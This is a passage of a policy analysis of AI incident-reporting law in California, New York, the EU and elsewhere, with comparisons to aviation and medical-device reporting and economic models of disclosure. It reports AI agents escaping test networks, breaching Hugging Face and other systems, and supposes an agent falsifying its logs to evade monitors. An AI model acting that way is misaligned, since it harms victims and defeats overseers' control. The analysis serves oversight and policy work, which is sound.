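| Anthropic's misconfigured tests | Apparently not | Probably, for the attacks on real systems | Arguable |
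| Visa applications | No | No | Probably |
| Police tip | No | No | Probably |

The federal definition covers more of the five incidents than any other, but it appeared only on October 16, after all of them had happened. New York and Illinois have largely copied California's definition, so neither would be likely to receive a mandatory report if all five happened again in 2027.

### OpenAI's request and Newsom's order

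On August 21, a month after admitting its role in the July breach, OpenAI publicly asked for changes to SB 53. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, it was the first major developer to do so and had once opposed the law. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, when the breach occurred, and to require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

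OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This closely describes what happened to Hugging Face, but it leaves out the wiki and any model that does damage without touching secrets, for example by deleting a hospital's appointments. OpenAI was already expanding its own monitoring after the breach, so a legal duty to monitor would cost it less than it would cost competitors that had not started. The request was still worth taking seriously, because it would extend the law to a period that SB 53 barely covers and its wording was only a starting point.

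Governor Newsom went further on September 18, when California's *Executive Order N-9-26* gave the Government Operations Agency until November 16 to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The agency had to consider placing independent verification organizations inside large developers' laboratories, having outsiders verify safety frameworks and risk assessments, and requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models. It also had to consider widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover "recently reported incidents from large frontier developers". The order also brought forward the state's deadlines for setting up its schemes for verifiers and auditors.

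A governor cannot change a statute by order, so the legal definition did not change. The order did revive parts of SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed two years earlier, as Kuang (2026) pointed out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*.

### California's November report

The agency's report, published on November 18, proposed replacing much of SB 53's reliance on developers' own promises. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes the plan. The state would write baseline safety standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Developers would report a wider range of incidents and keep verified plans for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement,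 in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

Four outside experts advised the agency, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies AI alignment and regulation. Legislators have started drafting bills based on the recommendations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra called the report "a starting point that I will build on", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026).

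Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1 in the week of December 7. It would require developers to report loss-of-control incidents, apply the law to more companies and let a state agency shut down models in an emergency. It would also lower the threshold for a catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. The lower threshold would have changed little in 2026, since none of the known incidents hurt anyone. The loss-of-control category would make far more difference, but it could miss a case like Anthropic's misconfigured tests if legislators define loss of control by whether the model disobeyed.

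These ideas have drawn criticism from opposite directions. SB 1047, which contained early versions of the baseline standards and the kill switch, met massive opposition from industry, and eight of California's members of Congress intervened in the debate. Newsom vetoed the bill and still says that was the right decision at the time. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, thinks the veto was a mistake. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, which supports Bauer-Kahan's bill, said that SB 53 may have made Californians "somewhat safer, but certainly not safe".

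The incidents give some support to both camps. SB 1047's duty to have safety protocols in place before training might have pushed OpenAI to look harder at what its staff saw in May. But a legal duty to have controls would not have made them work, since OpenAI already had controls meant to keep its models off the internet and the agents got past them.

A state shutdown order would have come too late to protect Hugging Face. The main intrusion ended about six days before OpenAI noticed it, and the company began stopping the test runs on the day of the alert. California officials could hardly have acted sooner. The power would be more useful against a developer that refused to stop, which has not happened in any known case. It would also carry risks. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes a power to shut down systems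 that state officials "deem dangerous", and hospitals or businesses that depend on a model would want a much stricter test.

Independent testing at every stage better fits what went wrong, because most of these failures occurred before release or in tests that only the developer could see. An outside evaluator at OpenAI in June might have asked why agents were reaching the internet. But outsiders make mistakes too. All four incidents in Anthropic's follow-up occurred in evaluations that one outside partner had built. A testing rule would need to cover how evaluators contain a model as well as what they measure.

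Even supporters of SB 53 accept that it needs to change. California's unfinished tasks, according to the Carnegie report by Ziosi and co-authors, include getting the government enough information about serious incidents.

### What developers disclosed, and what nobody knows about

The visa applications are the best evidence that voluntary disclosure can work. The State Department had received 20 incomplete forms and processed none, so it might never have traced them to an AI model. Anthropic reported them anyway, in the same month it filed for a stock market listing. Its search of 481 million transcripts also went well beyond what SB 53 requires.

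OpenAI's prompt announcement in July is weaker evidence, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public and was reconstructing what had happened, so OpenAI could not count on keeping its role secret. Two other cases are evidence against relying on developers. OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki for weeks and confirmed it only after outsiders had found it, and the company took a month to tell the Australian government about its breached website. Without a legal deadline, even a developer that intends to disclose an incident can choose when to do so, how much detail to give and whom to tell first.

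These cases don't show what share of incidents developers disclose. The governor's office counts dozens of recent escapes from test environments, but that count includes only those that someone found and made public. For example, two developers could each have agents that break their limits 40 times in a year. If one monitors its agents closely, finds 30 cases and publishes them all, while the other finds two and publishes neither, the public record would show 30 incidents at the first company and none at the second. A ranking based on that record would make the more careful company look more dangerous.

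Most of the disclosures came after July, when developers had started searching their old records, and several concerned events from the spring. Because the timing reflects when companies looked, the cluster is weak evidence of whether agents were misbehaving more often.

The cases also cannot show that a mandatory rule would have uncovered more. OpenAI's monitoring missed the wiki takeover, and Anthropic took two months to notice the police tip, so neither company would have known it had anything to report.

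The late-May observations at OpenAI are different because staff had already seen the behavior. If the law had required a report within 72 hours whenever an agent reached the internet without permission, someone at OpenAI would have had to decide in May whether to file one. A state agency might have done nothing with the report, but to write it, the team would probably have had to tell the people in charge of security. Those people did not have that information when they let the tests resume on July 5.

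## What happens after an incident is reported

After a developer reports an incident to California, the law requires almost nothing more of it. The Office of Emergency Services must review the report. According to the statute's text on CounselStack, that office or the attorney general may then send it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. Neither has to investigate, warn the victim or check that the developer has fixed anything.

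The agent in the earlier example left its test network and shut down a hospital's appointment system for a day. Suppose it also falsified its activity logs to keep the monitors from stopping it, and the developer concluded that this made the event reportable in California.

### Keeping the evidence

To find out why the agent left, an investigator needs the exact version of the model, its instructions, the commands it ran and any reasoning it wrote down. Some of this may disappear within weeks if the developer's systems delete old logs automatically. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to keep material for five years, but only the passages they redact from the documents they publish. US courts can penalize a company for destroying evidence after it should have expected a lawsuit. But the developer might not expect one until its staff understood what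 the agent had done, and the logs could already have been deleted by then.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, and signatories of the EU's Code of Practice agree to keep their records of a serious incident for at least five years.

According to Hoefer, the voluntary US guidance on control incidents calls for preserving evidence, keeping tamper-resistant logs and reconstructing what the agent did. An agent that can edit its own logs can mislead investigators as well as monitors, so the developer needs a copy the agent cannot reach. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend running agents on single-use infrastructure where possible. Wiping a machine after each task stops one agent from leaving messages for the next, but it also destroys evidence unless the developer has already copied the logs elsewhere.

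### Finding the cause

California's law does not require the developer to look for the cause of an incident. New York's report form will have the same four items as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but the state might use the rulemaking power described in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) to ask for more. California allows a developer to keep its report short but prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

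California's officials would also have trouble responding to incidents themselves. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behavior, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. Both need access to specialists who can evaluate an incident. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and co-authors adds that California still has to decide how to triage the information it receives.

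The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to investigate a serious incident. The provider may not, until it has informed the authorities, alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. For general-purpose models, signatories of the code include a root cause analysis in their reports. They update the report on an unresolved incident at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

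The AI Office can also demand information from developers and evaluate a model itself, with or without outside experts. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. Fischer and Presta report that it later judged OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face breach insufficient and opened an investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the case as a first test of whether the EU can enforce its AI rules. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the investigation also covers Anthropic. If the lawyers who dispute the act's reach are right, Europe's investigators may lose their powers in cases where agents escape from tests.

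No jurisdiction discussed here requires an independent investigation when a frontier model fails. A developer that investigates itself has an interest in blaming a badly configured network, which it can fix in a day, rather than a model it may be about to sell. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) wants the government to evaluate systemic failures with a view to regulation. Congress can subpoena several companies at once, which an evaluator invited by a developer cannot do, but it cannot easily keep a team of engineers ready for the next case.

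### Telling the people affected

SB 53 does not require the developer to tell an affected hospital anything, and the federal guidance on coordinating with affected parties is optional. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed.

The hospital urgently needs to know which files the agent opened, which passwords it obtained, and whether it left any software behind, and only the developer's logs contain that information. The developer would rather finish its investigation before sharing anything, to avoid having to correct itself later. OpenAI waited for this reason after one of its agents breached an Australian government website, and later apologized and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Fischer and Presta also recount that Google waited nearly two months to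 tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

A law could require that victims receive a short technical warning within a day or so, marked as preliminary, and a full account after the investigation. Victims could then change their passwords before the investigation ends, and they would lose little if the warning turned out to be wrong.

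### Checking the repair

If a large developer promised repairs in its safety framework, California could enforce that promise, but the state has no separate power to demand a repair plan or inspect the repairs. Europe requires developers to report corrective measures, but this helps only when a developer files a report. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, called RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in touch with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

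The federal guidance asks developers to verify and strengthen containment before their agents resume work. An outsider can easily check part of this by trying to reach the internet from a machine inside the test network. It is harder to check that the agent no longer tries to escape. If it escaped in one of every 200 runs before the repair, the developer would need about 600 runs without an escape afterwards to be fairly confident that the rate had fallen.

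### Passing on the lessons

Other developers may be running similar tests on similar networks, but they will learn little from California about reported incidents. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists due dates for these reports up to 2038. The first report could be nearly empty, since none of the known incidents of 2026 clearly met the state's definition.

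Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other developers have also agreed among themselves to share information about vulnerabilities, threats such as unauthorized access to their models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how this agreement was implemented and used. On October 28, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for AI incident reporting so that lessons would not stay within one country or company, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

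### GovAI's seven recommendations

The fullest proposal for closing these gaps is the brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for GovAI, published on September 18, 2026. Kara finds that the voluntary investigations of incidents such as the Hugging Face breach produced concrete lessons, but that their limited scope left important questions open. He makes seven recommendations to lawmakers:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses. The developer would have to report even if a monitor had stopped the agent at the edge of the test network.
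2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable attribution of agents, so that a victim or an investigator can tell whose agent was responsible.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbors to encourage candid, early reports.
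7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, follow up to make sure they do, and see that the lessons reach the rest of the industry.

Several of these recommendations would achieve little alone. An independent investigator who arrives after the logs are deleted can only interview people, and a duty to report near misses without protection for the reporter would produce guarded reports with little detail. The fifth recommendation is the cheapest and should probably come first, because a legislature can add an investigation later but cannot recover a deleted log. It would reduce privacy, since an agent's logs may contain whatever the agent read, including patients' names.

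Independent investigation is the most ambitious of the seven. Someone has to decide which incidents are serious enough to investigate, and the investigators need skills and computing power that mostly belong to the companies under investigation. Ten inquiries a year on the scale of METR's into the Hugging Face breach would use about $4 million of computing. That is less than 1% of the annual revenue of any large frontier developer, so the state could charge the developers for it. Finding skilled investigators would be harder than funding the computing.

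### Why candor is risky

Hoefer points out that the details that make a report useful to others can also be used against the company that wrote it. Suppose an engineer writes that two colleagues saw agents reaching the internet in May, and that the team resumed testing without telling the security staff. Another developer could use this to check its own procedures the same afternoon, but the hospital's lawyer could also read it to a jury.

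Companies that have been hacked already act on this fear. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) drew on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, insurers, forensic investigators and others. It found that lawyers often directed the response to a breach to keep the findings confidential, and told the technical investigators not to recommend improvements or not to write a full report. An AI developer's lawyers would have the same reasons to do this.

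Under US evidence law, a plaintiff generally cannot use a company's fix as proof that it had been negligent, but many courts do not extend this protection to the analysis behind the fix. A prosecution looks less likely than a lawsuit because, as Fischer and Presta note, the federal computer-misuse law requires intentional access, and nobody at the developer intended the agent to enter the hospital's network. Victims cannot sue under New York's law itself, according to IRMI, which publishes guidance on risk and insurance. The hospital could still sue for negligence and ask the court for the incident report.

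| Protection | Example | What it leaves open | Cost in public accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption from public-records law | SB 53 | A court can order the developer to produce its own copy | Outsiders cannot tell whether officials acted on a report |
| Limit on use in court | The 2022 federal law on cyber incidents | Victims can use logs and testimony | Victims lose the company's plainest account of what it knew |
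| Anonymized summaries | California's annual report | Officials still know the company's name | Customers cannot compare developers |
| Safe harbor for early reporters | Proposals from GovAI and IAPS | Depends on the exceptions | Some real violations go unpunished |

California chose the protection that does least to encourage candid reports. Its exemption keeps reports from journalists and researchers, but developers most fear disclosure to an opposing lawyer, such as a hospital's, who can still seek the reports through the court. The public therefore loses a good deal of information, while reports become only slightly more candid.

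Limiting how reports can be used in court addresses the problem directly. Under the 2022 law, which will require operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, neither the report nor any document written solely to prepare it can be used as evidence or demanded by the other side in a lawsuit. The underlying facts remain available, so the hospital could still obtain the logs and question the engineers, although a small hospital would find it much harder to piece the story together that way than to quote it from a report. The protection also has to exclude ordinary engineering records, because a company that could protect them by attaching them to a report would attach them all.

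Anonymity works badly when there are few developers. Anyone who had read about the hospital in the news could identify the developer from a one-line summary, so the state would have to make the summary too vague to learn from.

A safe harbor would waive certain penalties for developers that report an incident early and fully. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting developers from legal liability that results from taking part in a reporting system. It also proposes penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, with approved auditors to help detect it. The danger is that a developer could escape penalties for serious negligence by reporting promptly. A legislature can limit this risk by waiving only the state's fines, so that victims can still claim compensation. It could also deny the safe harbor to a company that had concealed the incident or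 had previously failed to fix the same fault.

Of the four options, narrowly limiting the use of incident reports in court and publishing an account of each serious case would have the least downside for the public. US aviation has worked roughly this way for decades.

### How aviation separates learning from punishment

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

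The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and pilots, set up a reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the collection of reports. It now receives about 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA removes identifying details, publishes many of the reports in a searchable database and sends alerts about hazards.

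The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who files within ten days of a violation can also avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of it another way. The violation must have been unintentional, and the pilot must have had no other violations in the previous five years.

A different body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. Airlines must notify it immediately and preserve the wreckage and the flight recorders. Manufacturers and airlines lend it engineers but may not send lawyers or insurers. The board publishes its findings and names the companies. Its conclusions about the cause cannot serve as evidence in a suit for damages, although the investigators' factual findings can. The board cannot enforce its recommendations. It has issued more than 15,000 and says that recipients have accepted over 80%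 of them.

Even this system can collect warnings without acting on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The board found that commercial planes and helicopters had come close to each other near the airport 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of those cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. GovAI's seventh recommendation is meant to address this kind of failure.

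### Why device makers report late

In the United States, medical device manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days if a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would probably cause one if it happened again. They have five working days if the danger calls for urgent action. Hospitals must report too. The FDA receives more than two million reports a year.

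Incident reporting systems still leave large gaps. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, estimated that fewer than 1% of medical device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that more serious problems were less likely to be reported. Congress extended the reporting duty to hospitals in 1990, so that figure is weak evidence of how much goes unreported today.

Late reporting of medical device incidents has persisted. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined about 4.4 million manufacturers' reports from late 2019 to the end of 2022. About 71% arrived within 30 days, 4.5% within 31 to 180 days, and 9.1% after more than 180 days. The rest had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, which suggests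 that a regulator could have reduced late reporting considerably by pursuing a few companies.

For years the FDA also let some manufacturers report known problems in bulk summaries to an internal database that the public could not search. Kaiser Health News reported in 2019 that the public database had received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers in 2016, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports had gone into the internal one. A surgeon who checked the public record would have thought the staplers far safer than they were. The FDA ended the program and released the data.

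### What explains the difference

Aviation uses both voluntary and mandatory reporting, and Dixon and Frase (2024) recommend both for AI in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. Aviation's record therefore does not show that voluntary reporting works and mandatory reporting fails. Nobody knows what share of pilots' errors is reported to NASA, so it cannot be compared with the 1% for devices. Aviation's mandatory accident reports are close to complete largely because an airliner crash is hard to hide. A device maker has to judge whether its product contributed to the death of someone who was already ill, and it has reasons to decide that the product did not.

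Pilots and device makers also get different treatment when they report. A pilot gains protection within days, from an agency that cannot punish her. A device maker sends its report to its own regulator, the FDA, which publishes it under the product's name. The report does not count as an admission, but plaintiffs' lawyers can read it. The FDA also has no equivalent of the accident board, which has its own investigators and publishes a report on each major failure. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treats whether a regulator or another agency runs the system as one of the main design choices.

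AI developers resemble device makers more than pilots because their reports come from companies, which have shareholders and lawyers, and the harm is often hard to notice or to trace to a particular model. A copy of NASA's system would suit the companies' engineers better than the companies themselves, because an engineer who saw agents reaching the internet could tell a neutral body without naming herself. But hundreds of thousands of people fly and maintain aircraft, while perhaps a dozen work on a given AI test, so her managers might guess at once who wrote the report.

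Aviation's practice of offering leniency in exchange for reports also depends on strict rules. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude has broken a regulation and may have her license suspended, so the FAA has a penalty it can waive. Under SB 53, an agent's escape is not itself a violation, so California has hardly any penalties to waive. A safe harbor would be worth more to developers in a state that already held them liable for poor containment.

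AI investigators could have one advantage over aviation investigators, because they can put the same model back in the same test network and run it a thousand times, changing one instruction at a time until they find what sends it toward the hospital. They can try this only if the developer has kept the model version and a copy of the network. These are much larger than a log file, and neither California nor the EU clearly requires the developer to keep them. Even with both, the model may behave differently if it detects that it is in a reconstruction.

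## Costs and incentives for developers

Testing and reporting cost a large developer little compared with building a model. A delayed release, a lawsuit or a lost customer can cost far more, and these costs influence whether a developer looks for flaws and discloses them.

### What compliance costs

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the most detailed estimate of compliance costs for general-purpose models. The nonprofit published it during negotiations over the AI Act to argue for stricter rules than those under discussion. The analysis used the European Parliament's version, the strictest being negotiated, and estimated that compliance would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment in a model. A model trained with 10^26 operations would cost about €2 billion to build and €1.4 million to bring into compliance. The compliance budget would pay for five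 extra staff at San Francisco salaries for a little over five months, an outside evaluation, and documentation.

Both figures are open to question. The €2 billion includes the full price of chips that the developer can reuse. If the same chips trained four models, compliance would cost about 0.26% of the investment in each, up from 0.07%. The €1.4 million for compliance looks low now that developers test agents as well as chatbots. The price for outside evaluation is a guess at what evaluators would charge in a mature market, because academics and nonprofits did most of this work in 2023. Even a compliance bill ten times as high would be less than 1% of €2 billion.

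Official estimates cover narrower duties. In the Federal Register (2024), the US Commerce Department proposed requiring developers to report quarterly on their largest training runs, their security and their red-teaming results. The department expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and estimated that they would spend 5,000 hours a year on it in total, an average of at least 333 hours each. US agencies must publish such estimates when they collect information, and an agency that wants a rule has some reason to keep its estimate low. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal.

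*How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, a newsletter article, cites a 2024 estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office that compliance for high-risk systems costs about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year after that. Most companies have not had to spend this yet. Amendments now in force have moved many of the high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

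| Cost | Best available figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Staff for internal evaluations | €362,500 to €644,000 per model | The Future Society |
| Outside evaluators | €101,000 to €410,000 per model | The Future Society |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 per model | The Future Society, adapting the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment |
| Regular reports to a government | 5,000 hours a year for all companies | US Commerce Department |
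| One high-risk system in the EU | $600,000, then $100,000 a year | German Federal Statistical Office |
| Triage of flaw reports | $3 million a year | Illustrative |
| A 30-day delay | $205 million in postponed revenue | Illustrative |
| Legal exposure and lost secrecy | No general figure | Depends on the flaw |

The triage estimate of $3 million a year assumes 10,000 reports, two hours on each and $150 an hour. Google's bounty program for generative AI received just over 140 reports in its first year, so a legal duty would have to produce about 70 times as many to cost this much.

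The $205 million figure for delay assumes a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue and a new model that would add 5% to it. The company would lose only part of that amount, because many customers would wait. But if even a tenth of the customers went to a rival, the delay would cost over ten times The Future Society's estimate of the total cost of compliance. This helps explain why companies that readily publish reports resist fixed waiting periods.

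Giving evaluators access also takes engineers' time and creates another way for secrets to leak. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues point out in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI. But the safety framework that a developer must publish is still subject to general laws, including false advertising law. A company that said it would retest its model after every update, and then did not, might face a false advertising claim as well as a fine under SB 53.

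Developers would spend some of this money anyway. The Future Society notes that they already run safety tests to satisfy users and existing laws, and counts only the additional work. According to Latham & Watkins, companies that already comply in California and New York will not need to spend significantly more to comply in Illinois until its audits begin in 2028. New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws.

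### The fines

| Law | Maximum fine | Maximum for a company with $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | The same |
| SB 315, Illinois | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | The same |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.5 billion |
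| EU Cyber Resilience Act | 2.5% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.25 billion |

The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Brookings. The amended act cut both by nine-tenths, so the fine for a first violation is now up to $1 million, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes.

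California's total could still grow, depending on how a court counts violations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' published policies, notes that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. If a court treated each day of a 30-day delay as a separate violation, the maximum would be $30 million.

The maximum European fine is easier to calculate but may overstate the risk. It depends on turnover in the previous financial year, so a fast-growing company would pay less than its current sales suggest. The Commission must also consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted. The Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, so it is too early to tell how close its fines will come to the maximum.

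### When reporting pays

A developer that knows of a problem and cares only about money will report it if

D < q(F + L)

D is the cost of disclosing the problem, including lost sales, legal work and any delay, and q is the chance that the problem will come out anyway. F is the fine for hiding it, and L is the additional liability and lost trust from hiding it. L excludes the cost of the flaw itself, which the developer may have to pay either way.

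Suppose the company with $50 billion in revenue discovers that its agents have been leaving a test network. Disclosure would cost $20 million. If the company conceals the problem, there is a 10% chance of later exposure, and the concealment would then add $50 million in lawsuits and lost customers. If the law requires a report, the company's choice depends on the fine as follows.

| Fine for concealment | Expected cost of silence at q = 10% | Chance of exposure above which reporting pays |
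|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California) | $5.1 million | 39% |
| $3 million (New York or Illinois, later violation) | $5.3 million | 38% |
| $50 million (EU, 0.1% of turnover) | $10 million | 20% |
| $1.5 billion (EU, maximum) | $155 million | 1.3% |

Under California's fine, the company saves about $15 million on average by not reporting a flaw. Tripling the fine would barely change that amount. The maximum European fine would easily make reporting worthwhile, but a fine of 0.1% of turnover, or $50 million, would not.

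Raising the chance of exposure, q, would do far more than raising a state fine. If q rose from 10% to 40%, reporting would pay even in California. Audits, protection for employees who speak up, and rules on keeping logs all raise q. Confidential treatment of reports lowers D, on the other side of the inequality. None of this helps if the law doesn't cover the event, because F is then zero. California's position was apparently that its law didn't cover the Hugging Face breach.

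The formula fits OpenAI's disclosure in July, when q was close to 100%, but does not explain why Anthropic reported its visa applications when q was low. A developer may value officials' long-term trust, its employees may refuse to hide an incident, and some managers think disclosure is right. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing rules than for predicting what a particular company will do.

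### How a reporting duty can discourage testing

A developer can also avoid choosing whether to disclose flaws by not testing for them. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) showed that compulsory disclosure can make this more attractive. In its analysis, a company does not know how dangerous its product is but can pay to find out, and buyers cannot tell whether it has done so. If disclosure is voluntary, a company announces good results and keeps quiet about bad ones. Silence makes buyers suspicious, but only up to a point, because the company may not have tested at all.

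In an invented example of this effect, a chatbot is equally likely to be safe or risky. The company earns $100 million if buyers know the chatbot is safe, $40 million if they know it is risky, and $65 million if they know it is untested.

If disclosure is compulsory, a company that tests earns either $100 million or $40 million, an average of $70 million. That is $5 million more than the $65 million it earns without testing, so it will pay up to that much for the test.

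Under voluntary disclosure, buyers think worse of a company that stays silent, so an untested chatbot might earn only $60 million. A company that tests earns $100 million if the result is good and can still earn $60 million by hiding a bad one. If the two results are equally likely, it earns $80 million on average, which makes the test worth up to $20 million. If the test costs $10 million, the company runs it only when it is free to hide the result.

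Polinsky and Shavell prove that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Buyers learn about the dangers that companies know of when disclosure is compulsory. However, more companies investigate when it is voluntary, and buyers then hear more good news.

According to the two economists, the problem would disappear if a government could perfectly regulate how companies look for risks, and the government should then require companies to disclose what they find. In the example, a company that must run the $10 million test anyway cannot save money by staying ignorant. This is the case for pairing a reporting duty with a testing duty, as the EU does in Article 55 of the AI Act. California pairs its reporting duty only with the tests that developers promise in their own frameworks, so a company can reduce what it might have to report by promising fewer tests.

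The argument assumes that regulators know which tests to require, which Polinsky and Shavell doubt. They mention US rules that required bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test resistance to a flame but not the toxicity of the smoke. AI regulation has similar gaps. For example, no law required Anthropic's search of its old transcripts. If a law severely punished developers for whatever such a search found but didn't require the search, other companies could decide not to do one. A testing duty therefore needs to cover monitoring and past records as well as tests before release.

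Requiring developers to read outsiders' reports also reduces the problem, because the researcher who found the letter trick pays for the search herself. This works only if she has legal protection.

Polinsky and Shavell's theoretical analysis suggests that compulsory disclosure would discourage testing, but the effect on AI developers is uncertain. The analysis assumes that the harm falls on buyers, who stop buying when they learn of it, whereas AI can also harm people who were never customers, such as a stranger whose address leaks. It also leaves out repairs. Developers test partly to fix faults and sell a better product, so they would probably keep doing much of their testing under compulsory disclosure. The analysis does not estimate how much testing a company would give up.

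### Evidence from data breaches

The 50 US states adopted their data breach notification laws at different times, so identity theft can be compared between states with and without a law. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used federal complaint data from 2002 to 2009 and found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

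The effect is small and depends on the data. Romanosky and colleagues estimated it at 5.7% in an earlier draft. In a post shared by the blogger Dissent (2010) in *Recommended*, Romanosky said that the first version of the study, which used data only up to 2006, found no significant effect.

Romanosky and colleagues expected data breach notification laws to work in two ways. People who receive a notice can freeze their credit or close an account, and companies can improve their security to avoid the expense and embarrassment of sending notices. Notices about AI flaws would rarely help people protect themselves, since a person who learns that a chatbot may give out her address can do little about it. An AI law would have to work mostly by pushing developers to improve their systems.

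Later work suggests that the details of a breach notification law matter more than whether it exists. In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari (2024) compared each state that changed its law with a weighted mix of states that had not. Basic notification laws reduced reports of identity theft by only about 3–5%. Laws that also required companies to notify a state regulator reduced them by about 10%. But where states made companies disclose even breaches with a low risk of harm, reports rose by about 5%.

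These results support reporting to an authority that can investigate, and they give a reason not to require a notice for every minor fault. However, they are based on complaints, and a notice may prompt more people to complain even if theft hasn't increased, which could explain part of the 5% rise.

Vaaler (2023), in *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working. But They Could*, is more pessimistic. He argues that the laws give companies weak incentives to invest in security, and that some may accept the risk and buy liability insurance. He examines the number and size of breaches as well as fraud. Breach counts are hard to interpret because, as Romanosky and colleagues point out, a disclosure law brings previously hidden breaches into the statistics, so the count could rise even if the law worked.

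Disclosure has changed conduct in other fields. Romanosky and colleagues cite research by Jin and Leslie, who found that restaurants' inspection scores rose and foodborne illness fell when customers could see hygiene ratings. Hamilton found that companies' share prices fell by 0.3% on the day the US government first published their toxic emissions, and Konar and Cohen found that the companies with the largest falls then cut their emissions the most. There is also evidence that publicity speeds up software patches. Restaurant scores and emissions figures let the public compare companies, but California will publish AI incidents only as anonymized totals, so investors could not tell which developer's shares to sell.

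### Customers, investors, insurers and rivals

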